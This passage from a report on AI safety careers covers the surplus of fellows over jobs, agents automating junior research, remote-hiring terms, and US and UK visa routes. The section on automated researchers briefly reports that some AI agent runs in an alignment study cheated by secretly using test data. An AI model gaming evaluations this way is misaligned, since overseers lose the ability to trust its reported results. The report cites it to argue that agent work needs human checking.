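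### More fellows than jobs

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete fellowships in 2026. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives figures of 600 technical staff, growing by 21% a year, and 500 other staff, growing by about 30%. At those rates, the field would add roughly 280 posts in a year (126 technical and 150 other), or one for every seven to nine people who complete a fellowship.

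That ratio is too pessimistic, because the estimate of jobs is too low. It excludes the lab and university staff missing from McAleese's list. One commenter also noticed that he had repeatedly revised his figures for past years upwards, and suggested that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low. McAleese replied that part of the change came from using a simpler method. The growth rates may also be out of date, as the technical one comes from a curve fitted to the years since 2010. Kidd said more recently that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that FAR.AI, a non-profit, was doubling.

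The 280 also includes only growth in headcount, not the vacancies that open when people leave the field.

However, some people do more than one fellowship. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had taken part in at least one of nine fellowships, and found that 21.5% had done at least one other and 11.1% had done another afterwards. Students may also return to their degrees without looking for a job.

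Even on more generous assumptions, there would be two or three fellows for each opening, and many of the openings would go to experienced applicants who had never been fellows. If the field were twice as large as McAleese estimated, it would have 2,200 staff and about 550 new posts. If 10% of the staff left each year (a guess, since nobody seems to have measured this), there would be around 770 openings in total. If 11% of the fellows went on to another fellowship, between 1,800 and 2,200 would be left.

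The 80,000 Hours job board posted an average of 105 AI-related jobs a month in 2024, or about 1,260 over the year. The fellows of 2026 would outnumber those adverts by nearly two to one, and few of them were for beginners. The board presumably posts more now, but fellowships have grown as well.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that about 80% of fellows stay in the field. For 80% of even 2,000 fellows to find work, there would have to be 1,600 posts, twice the generous estimate. Either the field is much larger than anyone has counted, or the fellows of 2026 will do worse than earlier fellows. The second seems more likely, at least in part. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, which at their usual size would total about 360 fellows, less than a fifth of all fellows. The rest attend programmes that employers may not know as well.

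Clay estimated that about 80% of fellows across all nine fellowships were working in AI safety, but he warned that this was only a rough indication. He judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, and his sample included only people who had listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. His figure may also include people who haven't found a permanent job. MATS, for example, offers a six-month extension and accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply for it. Fellows on the extension are doing AI safety research, but they will need a job when it ends.

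### What happens when agents do the junior work?

AI agents can now do much of the work that juniors used to learn on. MATS's interviewees expected less demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. They also said senior engineers got more out of AI tools than juniors, because seniors could see when the generated code was badly designed and tell the agent how to fix it. Juniors tended to accept such code, and somebody had to rewrite it later. Tools that make coding easier may therefore raise the standard a person has to meet to be worth hiring, which MATS calls the automation paradox.

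*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives stronger evidence of what agents can do. In the study, AI agents tried to make small language models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each behaviour, five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing their results. The agents found methods that worked on all ten, including on tests they had never seen and on larger models.

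Chen and colleagues also gave 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

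Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could learn from each attempt and were scored on the best of roughly 150. The task also suited automation because existing tests could score every attempt, but much of alignment research has no such tests.

Even so, the costs should worry anyone hoping to be paid for this kind of work. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day, although that excludes the computing cost of training the models. In an earlier experiment, an agent cost $22 an hour including training, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

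A fellow might spend three months on a project that involves proposing a fix, training a small model and measuring the result. Chen and colleagues suggest that humans should choose or build the tests, agents should search for promising methods, and humans should then refine them. Choosing what to measure takes judgement, which employers already find hardest to get from juniors. But the people the agents outperformed had two and a half years' experience on average, and many would have met the requirements for the jobs that beginners hope to reach, so automation may also affect jobs above entry level.

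Newcomers will plausibly gain. Kidd points out that the best tools are too new for anyone to have long experience with them, and that young people have often used them more than their seniors have. Agents can also give juniors quick feedback and let one person run experiments that once needed a team. Anthropic has published the code for its automated researchers, and each method they tried took about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. A student in Warsaw or Lagos with a modest grant could run the same kind of experiment.

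If experiments become cheap, organisations may also start more projects and want more people to direct the agents. Before the experiment with 28 researchers, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. Chen, the first author of the later study, was in Anthropic's fellowship programme, so at least one fellow's job has been to build and supervise automated researchers.

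Whether this helps somebody get hired is less certain. In Chen's study, 2.4% of the agents' runs involved cheating, such as secretly using data from the tests, so someone still has to check them. An employer would have to trust a junior to notice the cheating. If any applicant can produce a respectable paper with a team of agents, employers will also learn less about an applicant from a paper. They would then have even more reason to rely on people they have watched at work, which would make it harder for a talented stranger in another country to get hired.

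## Which organisations hire remotely, and whom do they take?

Several AI safety and effective altruism organisations hire people in most countries. Nearly all want staff whose working hours overlap with Europe's or America's, so someone in Lagos has more jobs to choose from than someone in Manila. Many other jobs labelled "remote" are open only to people who live in one country, usually the US.

### Organisations built for remote work

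A remote-first organisation plans its work for staff in different places, even if it keeps an office. Rethink Priorities, the American non-profit that runs the survey of effective altruists, is an example. Its staff all work remotely, from 15 countries. It considers applicants in most places if they already have the right to work where they live. It prefers American, European and African time zones because most of the team lives in them, and anyone further east has to join meetings at times that suit those zones.

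Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, is also fully remote. According to its 2026 advert, *Researcher / Senior Researcher*, it can hire in many countries between Pacific and Central European time. Its staff meet at three retreats a year, and it prefers candidates who can travel to them.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns and makes grants to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has about 40 staff, mostly in Europe and the US. It has four offices, but most of its work is online and the full team meets twice a year. In September 2026 it advertised for a *Special Projects Manager (Communications Team)*. It described the job as open to people anywhere, but required applicants to live in a time zone between UTC-8 and UTC+1. That range includes Los Angeles, London and Lagos, but not Nairobi, Delhi or Manila.

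Two other organisations advertise on FLI's job board. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which helps to start new organisations, preferred applicants whose working hours overlapped with those of the central US by at least four hours in its *Nonprofit Operations Manager & 501(c)(4) Specialist* advertisement (2025). The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), which studies how to assess and reduce the risks of advanced AI, opened its *Senior Technical Specialist, AI Risk Assessment* job to people anywhere, with occasional travel.

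Other organisations combine an office with a large remote staff. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports about 70 people worldwide. It has an office in Oxford, but around half its staff were remote when it published *Senior Legal Counsel*, an undated job advert. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, has an office in Berkeley and can also hire remotely in most countries, according to its advert *Research Engineer*, which was online in November 2026.

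FAR.AI's time zone rules depend on the job. Its job advert *Senior Research Engineer* asked for two hours' overlap with the Berkeley working day, which means working until about 7pm in London and around midnight in Bangalore. FAR.AI asked for three hours from a digital media manager and at least five from a recruiter, who would have to talk to American managers and candidates all day.

In spring 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, offered to hire in most countries but preferred people who lived in Washington, London or the Bay Area, or would move there (*International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager*). It also pays those people more for the same job, because they can meet officials and other contacts in person.

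Smaller organisations hire remotely too, though usually for one or two posts at a time. In June 2026 Kairos, which runs an online programme pairing newcomers with AI safety mentors, was looking for a remote research manager, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. That summer the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent suffering on a vast scale, advertised a part-time research manager job, either remote or in Oxford. Apart Research, known for its online research hackathons, is friendly to remote work but had no vacancy on the same board in June.

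Among AI developers, Cohere in Toronto and Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, are better known for remote work than the large labs. In 2025 both companies advertised remote and office jobs, and Hugging Face often limited the remote ones to the US or to Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Neither company trains models on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, so these jobs do not substitute for remote work at a leading lab.

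The table gives the most recent terms that each employer has published, which can differ from one job to the next.

| Organisation | Eligible countries | Time zones | Contract for people abroad | Meetings in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Most, though some jobs are US only | American, European or African preferred | Benefits follow local law, with extras | One all-staff retreat a year |
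| Epoch AI | Many | Pacific to Central European | Not stated | Three retreats a year |
| Future of Life Institute | Worldwide for some jobs, US only for others | UTC-8 to UTC+1 | Benefits depend on location | Twice a year |
| Future of Life Foundation | Worldwide | Four hours' overlap with US Central preferred | Employer of record | Not stated |
| CARMA | Worldwide | Not stated | Independent contractor | Occasional travel |
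| FAR.AI | Most | Two to five hours' overlap with the US | Employee in Singapore, employer of record or contractor elsewhere | Not stated |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Several | Pacific to Central European preferred | Employee in the UK, employer of record elsewhere | Two to four retreats a year |
| IAPS | Most | Not stated | Benefits follow local law, with extras | One retreat a year, optional |

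### When "remote" means one country

Jobs advertised as remote are often limited to particular countries. In June 2026, the main page of one job board, *Effective altruism jobs*, listed 291 opportunities in AI safety, animal welfare, global health and other causes. Fifty of the more recent ones gave a remote location. Of those, 32 named a single country (the US in 19 cases), eight covered a region or a few countries, and ten could be done from almost anywhere.

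The AI employers on that list followed the same pattern. LawZero, a safety organisation in Montreal, wanted a remote lawyer in the US. Coefficient Giving, a large funder, had two remote jobs, both for people in the US. The exceptions included Epoch AI and Timaeus, a research group that describes itself as remote-first, with hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London.

Job boards also get the restrictions wrong. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed two finance jobs at Rethink Priorities simply as "Remote". In the full advert, Rethink Priorities' *Finance Team*, the organisation limited both to people in the US with permission to work there. The opposite also happens. The June list marked a research engineer job at FAR.AI as US only, but by November FAR.AI was offering the same kind of job in most countries. (It may have changed the terms in between.)

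Even a remote-first employer decides job by job where its staff can live. The Future of Life Institute has a reputation for hiring globally, and in early 2026 its *Team Member, Operations* listing was open to people anywhere in the world. But that February it also wanted a communications associate on the American West Coast, and by July it was looking for someone in the US to join its Futures team.

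### Employee, employer of record or contractor

An organisation can pay someone in another country in three main ways. The first is to set up a legal entity there and employ the person directly, as the Centre for Effective Altruism does in Britain and FAR.AI does in Singapore. The person then has an ordinary local job, with tax deducted from their pay and whatever leave, pension and notice period local law requires. Setting up an entity takes time and money, so it makes sense only where an organisation expects to have several staff.

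An employer of record already has a legal entity in the worker's country. FLF uses one called Deel. Somebody in Poland who joined FLF would sign an employment contract with Deel or its local partner, but FLF would direct their work and pay Deel their salary plus a fee. Polish law would cover sick pay, holidays and dismissal. This can give them more protection than American colleagues have, because most US employers can dismiss staff without notice or a stated reason. They could still lose their job if the charity ran out of money, because the employer of record has no other work to offer.

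A contractor runs a small business with one main client, invoices that client, and handles their own tax, insurance and pension contributions. Contractors usually get no paid leave or sick pay, and only the contract determines how much notice either side must give. This arrangement is the cheapest and quickest for the organisation, but also the legally riskiest, because many countries treat a contractor as an employee if the client controls their hours and methods.

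Employers differ in how much they add to the legal minimum. Rethink Priorities' *Benefits and Perks* (2025), which also covers IAPS, promises all staff at least the parental leave their country requires. Where the law requires little or no leave, the two organisations offer between four and nine months, partly unpaid. FAR.AI lists health insurance, a small pension contribution and 25 days' paid leave, but only for full-time staff in the US. Staff elsewhere may get similar benefits through an employer of record, but they would have to ask.

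Some organisations offer short or part-time contracts. FAR.AI has advertised a three-month contract, with a possible extension, to improve its internal tools at $50 to $80 an hour. Epoch AI has hired contractors for 10 to 30 hours a week to collect data from research papers, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. For somebody unknown to an employer, a contract like this may be worth more than the pay, because a few months' work produces the kind of reference that safety organisations trust most.

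### Three employers on one job board

FLI, FLF and CARMA advertise different terms for remote workers, though an applicant could easily take them for one employer because all three post their jobs under the heading "Future of Life Organizations". CARMA sets the widely copied condition that people outside the US can work only as contractors, without visa sponsorship. FLI's September advert included no such condition, and FLF offers employment through Deel.

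CARMA is a project of Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs, a Californian charity, and not a separate legal body. The charity is its fiscal sponsor, so it receives CARMA's money and employs its staff. CARMA tells applicants that its sponsor can employ only people with permission to work in the US. Anyone else would be an independent contractor with "project-focused responsibilities". That phrase is probably meant to keep the role from counting as employment, but CARMA also describes the role as full-time, which fits awkwardly with contractor status.

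The risk assessment job pays $140,000 to $220,000 a year, "plus good benefits if a U.S. employee". A contractor gets only the pay. A contractor on the lowest rate who was paid by the day and took off 25 of the year's 260 working days would lose about $13,500, and would also have to buy health insurance and save for a pension. But $140,000 is a very high income in most of the world, and many people in Nairobi or Warsaw would happily accept those terms.

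The lack of visa sponsorship matters more to someone who hopes the job will lead to work in Berkeley or Washington. A contractor can build a record of work with CARMA, but CARMA won't help them transfer to an American office later. FAR.AI sponsors visas for staff who work in person, and IAPS and Rethink Priorities may do so in some cases.

CARMA's restrictions seem to come from its particular sponsor. IAPS also depends on another charity for its legal status, but that charity, Rethink Priorities, already knows how to employ people abroad. FAR.AI once had terms like CARMA's. When it started in 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research, it offered no visas for its first roles and paid people outside the US as contractors, according to a founder's reply to *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research*. It now has more than 50 staff, an entity in Singapore and an employer of record. CARMA's terms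 could also improve if it grows or changes sponsor, but its 2026 adverts repeated the old terms.

CARMA's jobs also stay open for a long time. In June 2026 Jobera's *Futureof Life* showed five adverts that had been online for about a year, and Working Nomads' *Future of Life Organizations* still listed four of them as active in late October. CARMA may be unable to find the right people, or it may leave adverts up to collect applications. Either way, an advert for a remote job is weak evidence that the organisation is about to hire someone.

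### What remote employers ask for

Seventeen remote jobs that these organisations advertised in 2025 and 2026, some since filled, give a fair idea of what applicants need. Six required a minimum number of years' experience. Rethink Priorities wanted one year from a finance associate and three from an accountant, and FLF wanted three years and an undergraduate degree from its operations manager. FAR.AI asked for at least four years from a digital media manager and four to six from a recruiter. CARMA wanted five or more for its risk assessment job, but would consider less senior people with enough expertise.

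Degrees mattered mainly in research. CARMA required an advanced degree in science or engineering, and preferred a doctorate, for its *Senior Researcher, Civil Safety Sciences*, who would look for new kinds of hazard that AI makes possible. According to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board in May 2026, an employer with a fully remote interpretability job wanted a doctorate or equivalent research experience in mathematics, physics, neuroscience, computer science or complexity science, and the team would meet two to four times a year.

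Other employers cared more about what people could do. FAR.AI's research engineers need significant experience in software or machine learning, which they can show through open-source code or papers. FAR.AI also encourages good programmers who are new to machine learning to apply. Its senior engineers must also have mentored others. IAPS wanted researchers who could carry out large projects mostly on their own, and those who would follow Chinese AI needed strong Mandarin. Epoch AI invited people to apply whatever their credentials, and Rethink Priorities required no academic qualifications for its head of communications and development.

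Many of the employers also wanted people who could work independently. Rethink Priorities wanted finance staff who were comfortable working alone. In its 2025 advert for an *AI Safety Investigator* to examine AI companies' safety practices, FLI asked for somebody who wanted to work with minimal supervision. This is reasonable when time zones may leave a manager unavailable for half of an employee's working day, but it is hard for a newcomer to prove that they can work this way.

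### Do remote jobs ask for more?

Judging by their adverts, organisations hiring remotely mostly don't ask for more experience than others. Among the six remote jobs with a stated minimum, the median was three and a half years. In AIS Hiring Snapshot's count of 69 AI safety openings, the median was four. Both figures come from a handful of adverts and cover different kinds of work, so the half-year difference isn't meaningful.

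FAR.AI allows a better comparison because it uses one advert, with the same requirements, for people in Berkeley and people working remotely. For a research scientist, FAR.AI suggested a doctorate or several years' research experience. The doctorate in the interpretability advert therefore probably reflects the kind of research more than the fact that the job was remote.

Organisations and programmes that allow remote work only as an exception, such as OpenAI and the MATS and Astra fellowships, explicitly set a higher bar for remote applicants. A remote applicant who is good but not outstanding has better odds at FAR.AI or Epoch AI than at an office-based organisation that would have to make an exception.

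Competition may also be tougher than applicants would expect from the requirements, because people can apply from most of the world, including experienced people in the hubs who would rather work from home. None of these employers publishes acceptance rates by location, so outsiders can't tell how much this matters.

Remote-first employers seem to rely less on whom an applicant knows. FAR.AI gives engineers a 72-minute programming test, two interviews and a paid trial of up to a week. Rethink Priorities uses paid tests and refuses applicants' requests to meet the people running the hiring round. It also assesses its own staff blindly when they apply for another post. These methods suit a stranger in another country much better than personal recommendations do, though both organisations also hire plenty of people who are already well connected.

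Some junior jobs are remote, mostly in operations. Rethink Priorities advertised for a special projects associate in spring 2026 at $55,000 to $70,000, and the Centre for Effective Altruism has offered entry-level jobs on its events team that could be done in an office or remotely. Junior remote research jobs are rarer. But FAR.AI promises its engineers regular one-to-one meetings, code review and pair programming (two people working on the same code at once), so remote staff can get close supervision if the employer is willing to pay for it.

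### The people employers struggle to find

People with unusual skills might expect more say over where they work. A fellow in the Astra programme analysed 3,654 AI safety and security adverts from 80,000 Hours' job board, from March 2023 to March 2026, to see which skills employers want. The board's staff had tagged each advert with the main skills it required. Research was the most common, at 43%, followed by policy (24%), software engineering (21%), operations (19%) and information security (19%).

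Of the AI labs' 645 adverts, by contrast, 48.7% called for information security, 39% for software engineering and 37% for research. This probably overstates security's share of the labs' overall hiring, because the board lists only jobs that its staff think are useful for reducing risk, which excludes most ordinary product engineering and sales jobs.

Of 349 leadership posts with titles such as "director", "head" or "chief", only 8.6% were tagged as needing research skills, while 52% were tagged for management, 35.5% for operations and 21% for both. The tags record only the most important skills, so some of these leaders would still need to understand the research.

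These figures measure demand but don't show how many good candidates apply, so people who hire give better evidence of a shortage. In 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, Ryan Kidd of MATS sees a shortage of research managers, who help researchers plan projects and keep them on track. The job requires some knowledge of the field, experience of managing people and a willingness to support other people's research, but most people who know the field want to do research themselves. Kidd also sees a shortage of executives, especially people who have run and expanded a team of 30 or more.

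The available training makes this plausible. About seven fellowships, with around 300 places in 2026, prepare people for work other than research. That is a small fraction of the number of places for research and policy. Organisations can hire an experienced accountant or lawyer from outside the field, but they find it harder to hire somebody who can run a research programme and also tell which parts of it matter. The evidence of a shortage is weaker for security specialists. Labs clearly want many of them and few AI safety courses train them, but the wider technology industry employs a great many.

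### Does being scarce get anyone remote terms?

Kairos, the Center on Long-Term Risk and IAPS all advertised remote research manager jobs in 2026, and IAPS offered $110,000 to $130,000. Rethink Priorities was willing to hire the leader of a new AI strategy team anywhere in the world, at a salary of $120,000 to $200,000. The Centre for Effective Altruism has advertised for a fully remote chief operating officer at around £170,000 or more.

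But all of these organisations also hire junior people remotely, so we can't conclude from these jobs that they allow remote work because suitable candidates are scarce. If scarcity were the reason, the same employer would be more flexible about location for the people it finds hardest to recruit, and there is little sign of that. IAPS had the same location rules for its manager as for its researchers, and Coefficient Giving restricted both a managing director and a partnerships associate to the US.

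FAR.AI wanted its head of engineering, a post paying $200,000 to $350,000, to live in the US, while ordinary research engineers could live in most countries. METR is also more flexible about location for researchers than for operations staff. Someone who manages a team or runs an office may need to be near it, and that can matter more to an employer than how hard the person was to find.

The AI labs that most want security specialists give them the least choice about where to work. In June 2026 OpenAI was looking for a data centre security engineer in San Francisco, and Anthropic for a threat intelligence engineer in San Francisco, New York or London. Smaller AI security firms were more flexible about location. 0Labs advertised a remote job for a security research engineer, and Irregular advertised one for an engineer to run its software systems, but both jobs were open only to people in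 the US.

A candidate with rare experience may be able to negotiate better terms in private than an employer advertises. OpenAI's exception for outstanding researchers shows that some employers are flexible. For most people, though, an employer's general policy is a better guide to what they will be offered than how rare their experience is, so an experienced manager in Warsaw should probably start with organisations that already employ people in Poland or nearby.

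Getting that experience may still require a move. In 2026 Kairos and Constellation launched a three-month residency in Berkeley for 15 to 30 future managers, organisers and founders, with workspace, housing and a budget for their projects. The only remote option was a part-time extension for selected residents afterwards.

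## What does it take to move to the US or UK for this work?

An engineer with a job offer in London can usually start within a couple of months, as long as the employer has a licence to sponsor foreign workers and the salary is high enough. Taking a job in Berkeley often depends on winning a visa lottery, and people who win in March can't start until October. Both countries have changed their rules repeatedly over the past two years. As of December 2026, a pending court case could still bring back a $100,000 US visa fee.

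### The H-1B lottery

The H-1B is the standard American visa for a foreign graduate with a job offer. It requires specialised knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree, and lasts three years with a possible three-year extension, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026). Congress allows 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with a master's degree or doctorate from an American university. Demand has far exceeded those 85,000 places, according to Cozen O'Connor's *FY2027 H-1B Lottery Registration Period Announced*, so employers have to pay $215 to enter each candidate in a lottery.

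In 2026, employers registered candidates for the draw in March and had 90 days from 1 April to file a full petition for anyone selected. The law firm Ogletree Deakins gives 1 October as the earliest start date. Someone who gets an offer in May has missed that year's draw and will wait about 17 months to start work, even if they are selected in the next one.

Until 2026, every candidate in the draw had the same chance, apart from the extra places for people with American postgraduate degrees. *FY 2027 H-1B Cap Initial Registration Period Opens on March 4*, a notice to employers from US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides these cases, introduced a new process that favours higher-skilled and higher-paid workers. It compares the salary on offer with local pay for the same occupation to assign one of four wage levels, then enters the candidate once at the lowest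 level and four times at the highest. When the government proposed the rule, it estimated the chances of selection at about 15%, 31%, 46% and 61%, from the lowest level to the highest. The real odds may be better now, because large IT outsourcing firms are registering significantly fewer people (Kulkarni, 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee for another year*).

This helps the labs, because a salary of $300,000 will probably put even a young engineer in the top level, while a charity that pays half as much for the same job may enter its candidate only once or twice.

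But charities may be able to avoid the draw. Universities, non-profits affiliated with them, and non-profit or government research organisations are exempt from the annual limit and can file at any time of year. A safety group such as METR might qualify if it can show that research is fundamental to its work, which would be harder for a group that mainly runs courses or campaigns. The exemption applies only to jobs at exempt organisations, so a researcher who came to Berkeley this way and later wanted to join Anthropic would normally have to enter the draw.

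### The $100,000 fee

In September 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation requiring employers to pay $100,000 with certain new H-1B petitions. Employers had previously paid $2,000 to $5,000, depending on their size, according to NTD's *Federal Judge Upholds Trump's $100,000 Fee for H-1B Visas* (2025).

The fee applied mainly to hiring from abroad. Envoy Global's *Understanding the $100,000 H-1B Fee*, a guide for employers updated in November 2026, explains that it covered people outside the US without a valid H-1B, but not renewals or students already in the country who switched to an H-1B without leaving. Small employers and non-profits had no exception, so a research charity exempt from the H-1B lottery could still owe $100,000. The government could waive the fee in the national interest, but USCIS said it would do so only in "extraordinarily rare" circumstances.

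Judges have disagreed about whether the fee is legal. In December 2025 Judge Beryl Howell in Washington upheld it, and the losing side appealed. In June 2026 a Massachusetts judge ruled against it in a case brought by twenty states, reasoning that the payment was in substance a tax (Sorokin, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*). The government appealed, but on 24 July a higher court refused to suspend the ruling during the appeal. A California judge has also thrown out the policies behind the fee because the agencies hadn't followed required rulemaking procedures, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*.

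As of November, USCIS was not collecting the fee. But Trump renewed the underlying restriction until 21 September 2027 in a proclamation dated 18 September, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (The White House, 2026). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg advises employers to treat the July decision as meaningful but not final. An employer that registers someone in March 2027 therefore can't be sure what it will owe when it files in April. The $100,000 fee is perhaps a third of a lab engineer's annual salary, but a charity with ten staff might have to choose between paying it and hiring somebody else.

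### Other ways into the US

The O-1 visa is for people with "extraordinary ability". It has no annual limit or lottery, and the $100,000 fee never applied to it. A scientist or engineer normally has to meet at least three of eight criteria, which include winning major prizes, publishing research, reviewing other people's work, receiving press coverage, holding a critical job at a distinguished organisation, and earning high pay. An officer then decides whether the evidence as a whole puts the person near the top of their field. An American employer or agent has to file the petition, and the first visa lasts up to three years.

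These criteria fit juniors badly because they mostly measure recognition, which tends to come years after ability. Few 24-year-olds have reviewed papers for a conference or held a critical job. AI safety researchers may also have trouble because some of their best work appears in blog posts or is never shared outside the lab, and an immigration officer can't easily judge its quality.

New graduates of American universities have a better option. Under the long-standing rules on optional practical training (OPT), they can work for a year in a job related to their degree, and science and engineering graduates can apply for two more. Three years usually means three H-1B draws. With a 15% chance each time, a graduate would have a 39% chance of winning at least once, and with 31% it would be 67%. The physics organisation AIP noted that being able to switch without paying the $100,000 removed a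 major barrier for students. (In 2025 the government put practical training on its list of rules to rewrite, so students should check the terms with their university.)

The J-1 exchange visa covers internships of up to a year, traineeships of up to 18 months and research visits of up to five years. Only organisations approved by the State Department can sponsor it. Many universities are approved, but a small charity would usually go through a specialist agency. Some J-1 holders have to spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or a green card (permanent residence), so the J-1 can be an awkward choice for anyone who hopes to stay.

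Visa options also depend on nationality. Canadians and Mexicans in certain professions can use the TN visa, and Australians have the E-3. Nigerians have had fewer options since January 2026, when the US stopped issuing most of them visitor, student and exchange visas. In June a federal court ruled against a separate USCIS policy of holding up applications based on applicants' nationality, according to Jackson Hertogs' *Federal court decisions invalidate both the $100,000 H1B fee* (2026).

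### The British routes

Most people with a British job offer use the Skilled Worker visa, which has no lottery. The government's guide *Skilled Worker visa* lists the minimum salary as £41,700 or the going rate for the occupation, whichever is higher. Some applicants need only £33,400. These may include people under 26 or still studying, according to Morgan Smith Immigration's *Skilled Worker visas in 2026*. This is one of the few rules in either country that favours junior applicants.

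The employer needs a sponsor licence. A charity or small business pays £611 for one, and a larger organisation pays £1,682. The Home Office usually takes about eight weeks to process the application. The employer then issues a certificate of sponsorship, and the worker has three months to apply for the visa.

The UK's Global Talent visa doesn't require a job offer. It is for leaders or potential leaders in research, digital technology or the arts, and lasts up to five years at a time. Applicants first need an endorsement unless they have won one of the listed prizes. For digital technology, the endorsement comes from Tech Nation, which accepts either "exceptional talent" or "exceptional promise". People in the second category are likely to have less than five years' experience in technology, according to *Work in the UK as a leader in digital technology*. They still have to prove that they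 could become leaders, so a good but ordinary engineer may fail. The American O-1 visa has no equivalent category for people with short records.

Two other visas depend on where somebody studied. The Graduate visa lets people who have just finished a British degree stay and work without a sponsor. It lasts three years after a doctorate. After other degrees it lasts two years, or 18 months for anyone who applies from 1 January 2027. The High Potential Individual visa is for people who graduated in the past five years from a leading university outside the UK. It lasts two years, or three after a doctorate, and the government caps the number of applications. From April 2026 the fee was £937 for the Graduate visa and £880 for the High Potential Individual visa, according to *UK Home Office Fees Increasing from 8 April 2026*.

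The list of eligible universities is short, and many of them are American. A Stanford graduate who is repeatedly passed over in the H-1B lottery could move to London without a job offer, but an equally able graduate of a university in Nairobi probably couldn't.

| Route | New graduate | Experienced engineer | Independent researcher | Fellow on a short programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B (US) | Yes, but low pay hurts the odds | Yes | Not without an employer | Too slow |
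| O-1 (US) | Rarely | With a strong record | With a strong record and an agent | Rarely |
| J-1 (US) | Internship or traineeship | Traineeship or research visit | If a university hosts them | With an approved sponsor |
| OPT (US) | After an American degree | Only soon after an American degree | Often possible in the first year | If the work fits the degree |
| Skilled Worker (UK) | Yes, sometimes on lower pay | Yes | No | Rarely |
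| Global Talent (UK) | With exceptional promise | With a strong record or promise | Yes, if endorsed | Possible, but slow |
| High Potential Individual (UK) | From a listed university | Within five years of the degree | On the same terms | On the same terms |
| Graduate (UK) | After a British degree | Only soon after a British degree | On the same terms | On the same terms |

Fellows often have no employer, and a programme may end before a work visa is granted. MATS reportedly used to help its fellows enter both countries as visitors. Its 12-week programme fits within the 90 days that citizens of about 40 mostly rich countries can spend in the US without a visa, but Astra's programme, at more than five months, doesn't. The UK usually allows visitors six months. Entry costs £20 for people who need only an electronic authorisation and £135 for those who need a visa, according to the University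 of Manchester. Neither country lets visitors take a job. A fellowship with a stipend may count as one, depending on its terms, so fellows need the programme's advice before they travel.

### One engineer, two offers

Suppose a machine-learning engineer in Bangalore has a bachelor's degree, three years' experience and no published papers. In early December 2026 she gets two offers, one from a start-up in Berkeley and one from a large company in London that already has a sponsor licence.

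The Berkeley start-up has to wait until March to enter her in the draw. If its salary puts her in the second wage level, she has about a 31% chance, based on the government's estimate. If she wins, the start-up files its petition in the spring and she starts in October, ten months after the offer. If she loses, it can try again in March 2028. Two attempts would give her a 52% chance, but few start-ups will keep a job open for nearly two years. She probably couldn't get an O-1 yet.

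The London company can issue her certificate almost immediately. She would usually get a decision about three weeks after applying and proving her identity, and could be at work by February. Her application is very likely to succeed if the job and salary qualify and her documents are in order.

London's fees are more predictable, but she would owe more of them herself. A visa for up to three years costs £819 from abroad and the employer's certificate costs £525, according to NHS Employers' *Increases to visa fees announced* (2026). She would also pay a healthcare surcharge of £1,035 a year. The company would pay the Immigration Skills Charge, a levy on hiring foreign workers, which is £1,320 a year according to NHS Employers' *Skilled Worker Route*. Over three years, she would pay £3,924 and the company would pay £4,485.

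| | Berkeley start-up | London company |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | H-1B | Skilled Worker |
| Chance of getting it | About 31% per draw at the second wage level | Very high if she and the job qualify |
| Earliest start | October 2027 | January or February 2027 |
| Employer's government fees | $2,000 to $5,000, plus $100,000 if the fee returns | £4,485 |
| Her own government fees | A few hundred dollars | £3,924, unless the company pays |
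| Can a partner work? | Usually not at first | Yes |

A charity hiring in London would pay less than a large company because its skills charge is lower, at £480 a year. Including the employer's sponsor licence, the total for employer and worker would be £6,500 at a charity and £10,091 at a large company. These totals agree with RBS Mentor's *How much does it cost to sponsor a Skilled Worker in 2026?* (2026), which puts a three-year hire at between £6,500 and just over £10,000.

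These prices are all from April 2026. Some fees may have changed since, because *UK visa fees* (UK Visas and Immigration, 2014), last updated in September 2026, also has a table dated 8 October.

Nearly four-fifths of the engineer's own bill is the healthcare surcharge, which the government raised by 66% in February 2024 (Brindle (2024), in *Q&A*). She has to pay all three years of it when she applies. According to the government's *How much it costs*, she also needs £1,270 in savings unless her employer certifies that it will support her for the first month. A new graduate in India or Kenya could easily have the skills for the job but not £5,000 in cash, so employers who want to hire such people should offer to pay in advance.

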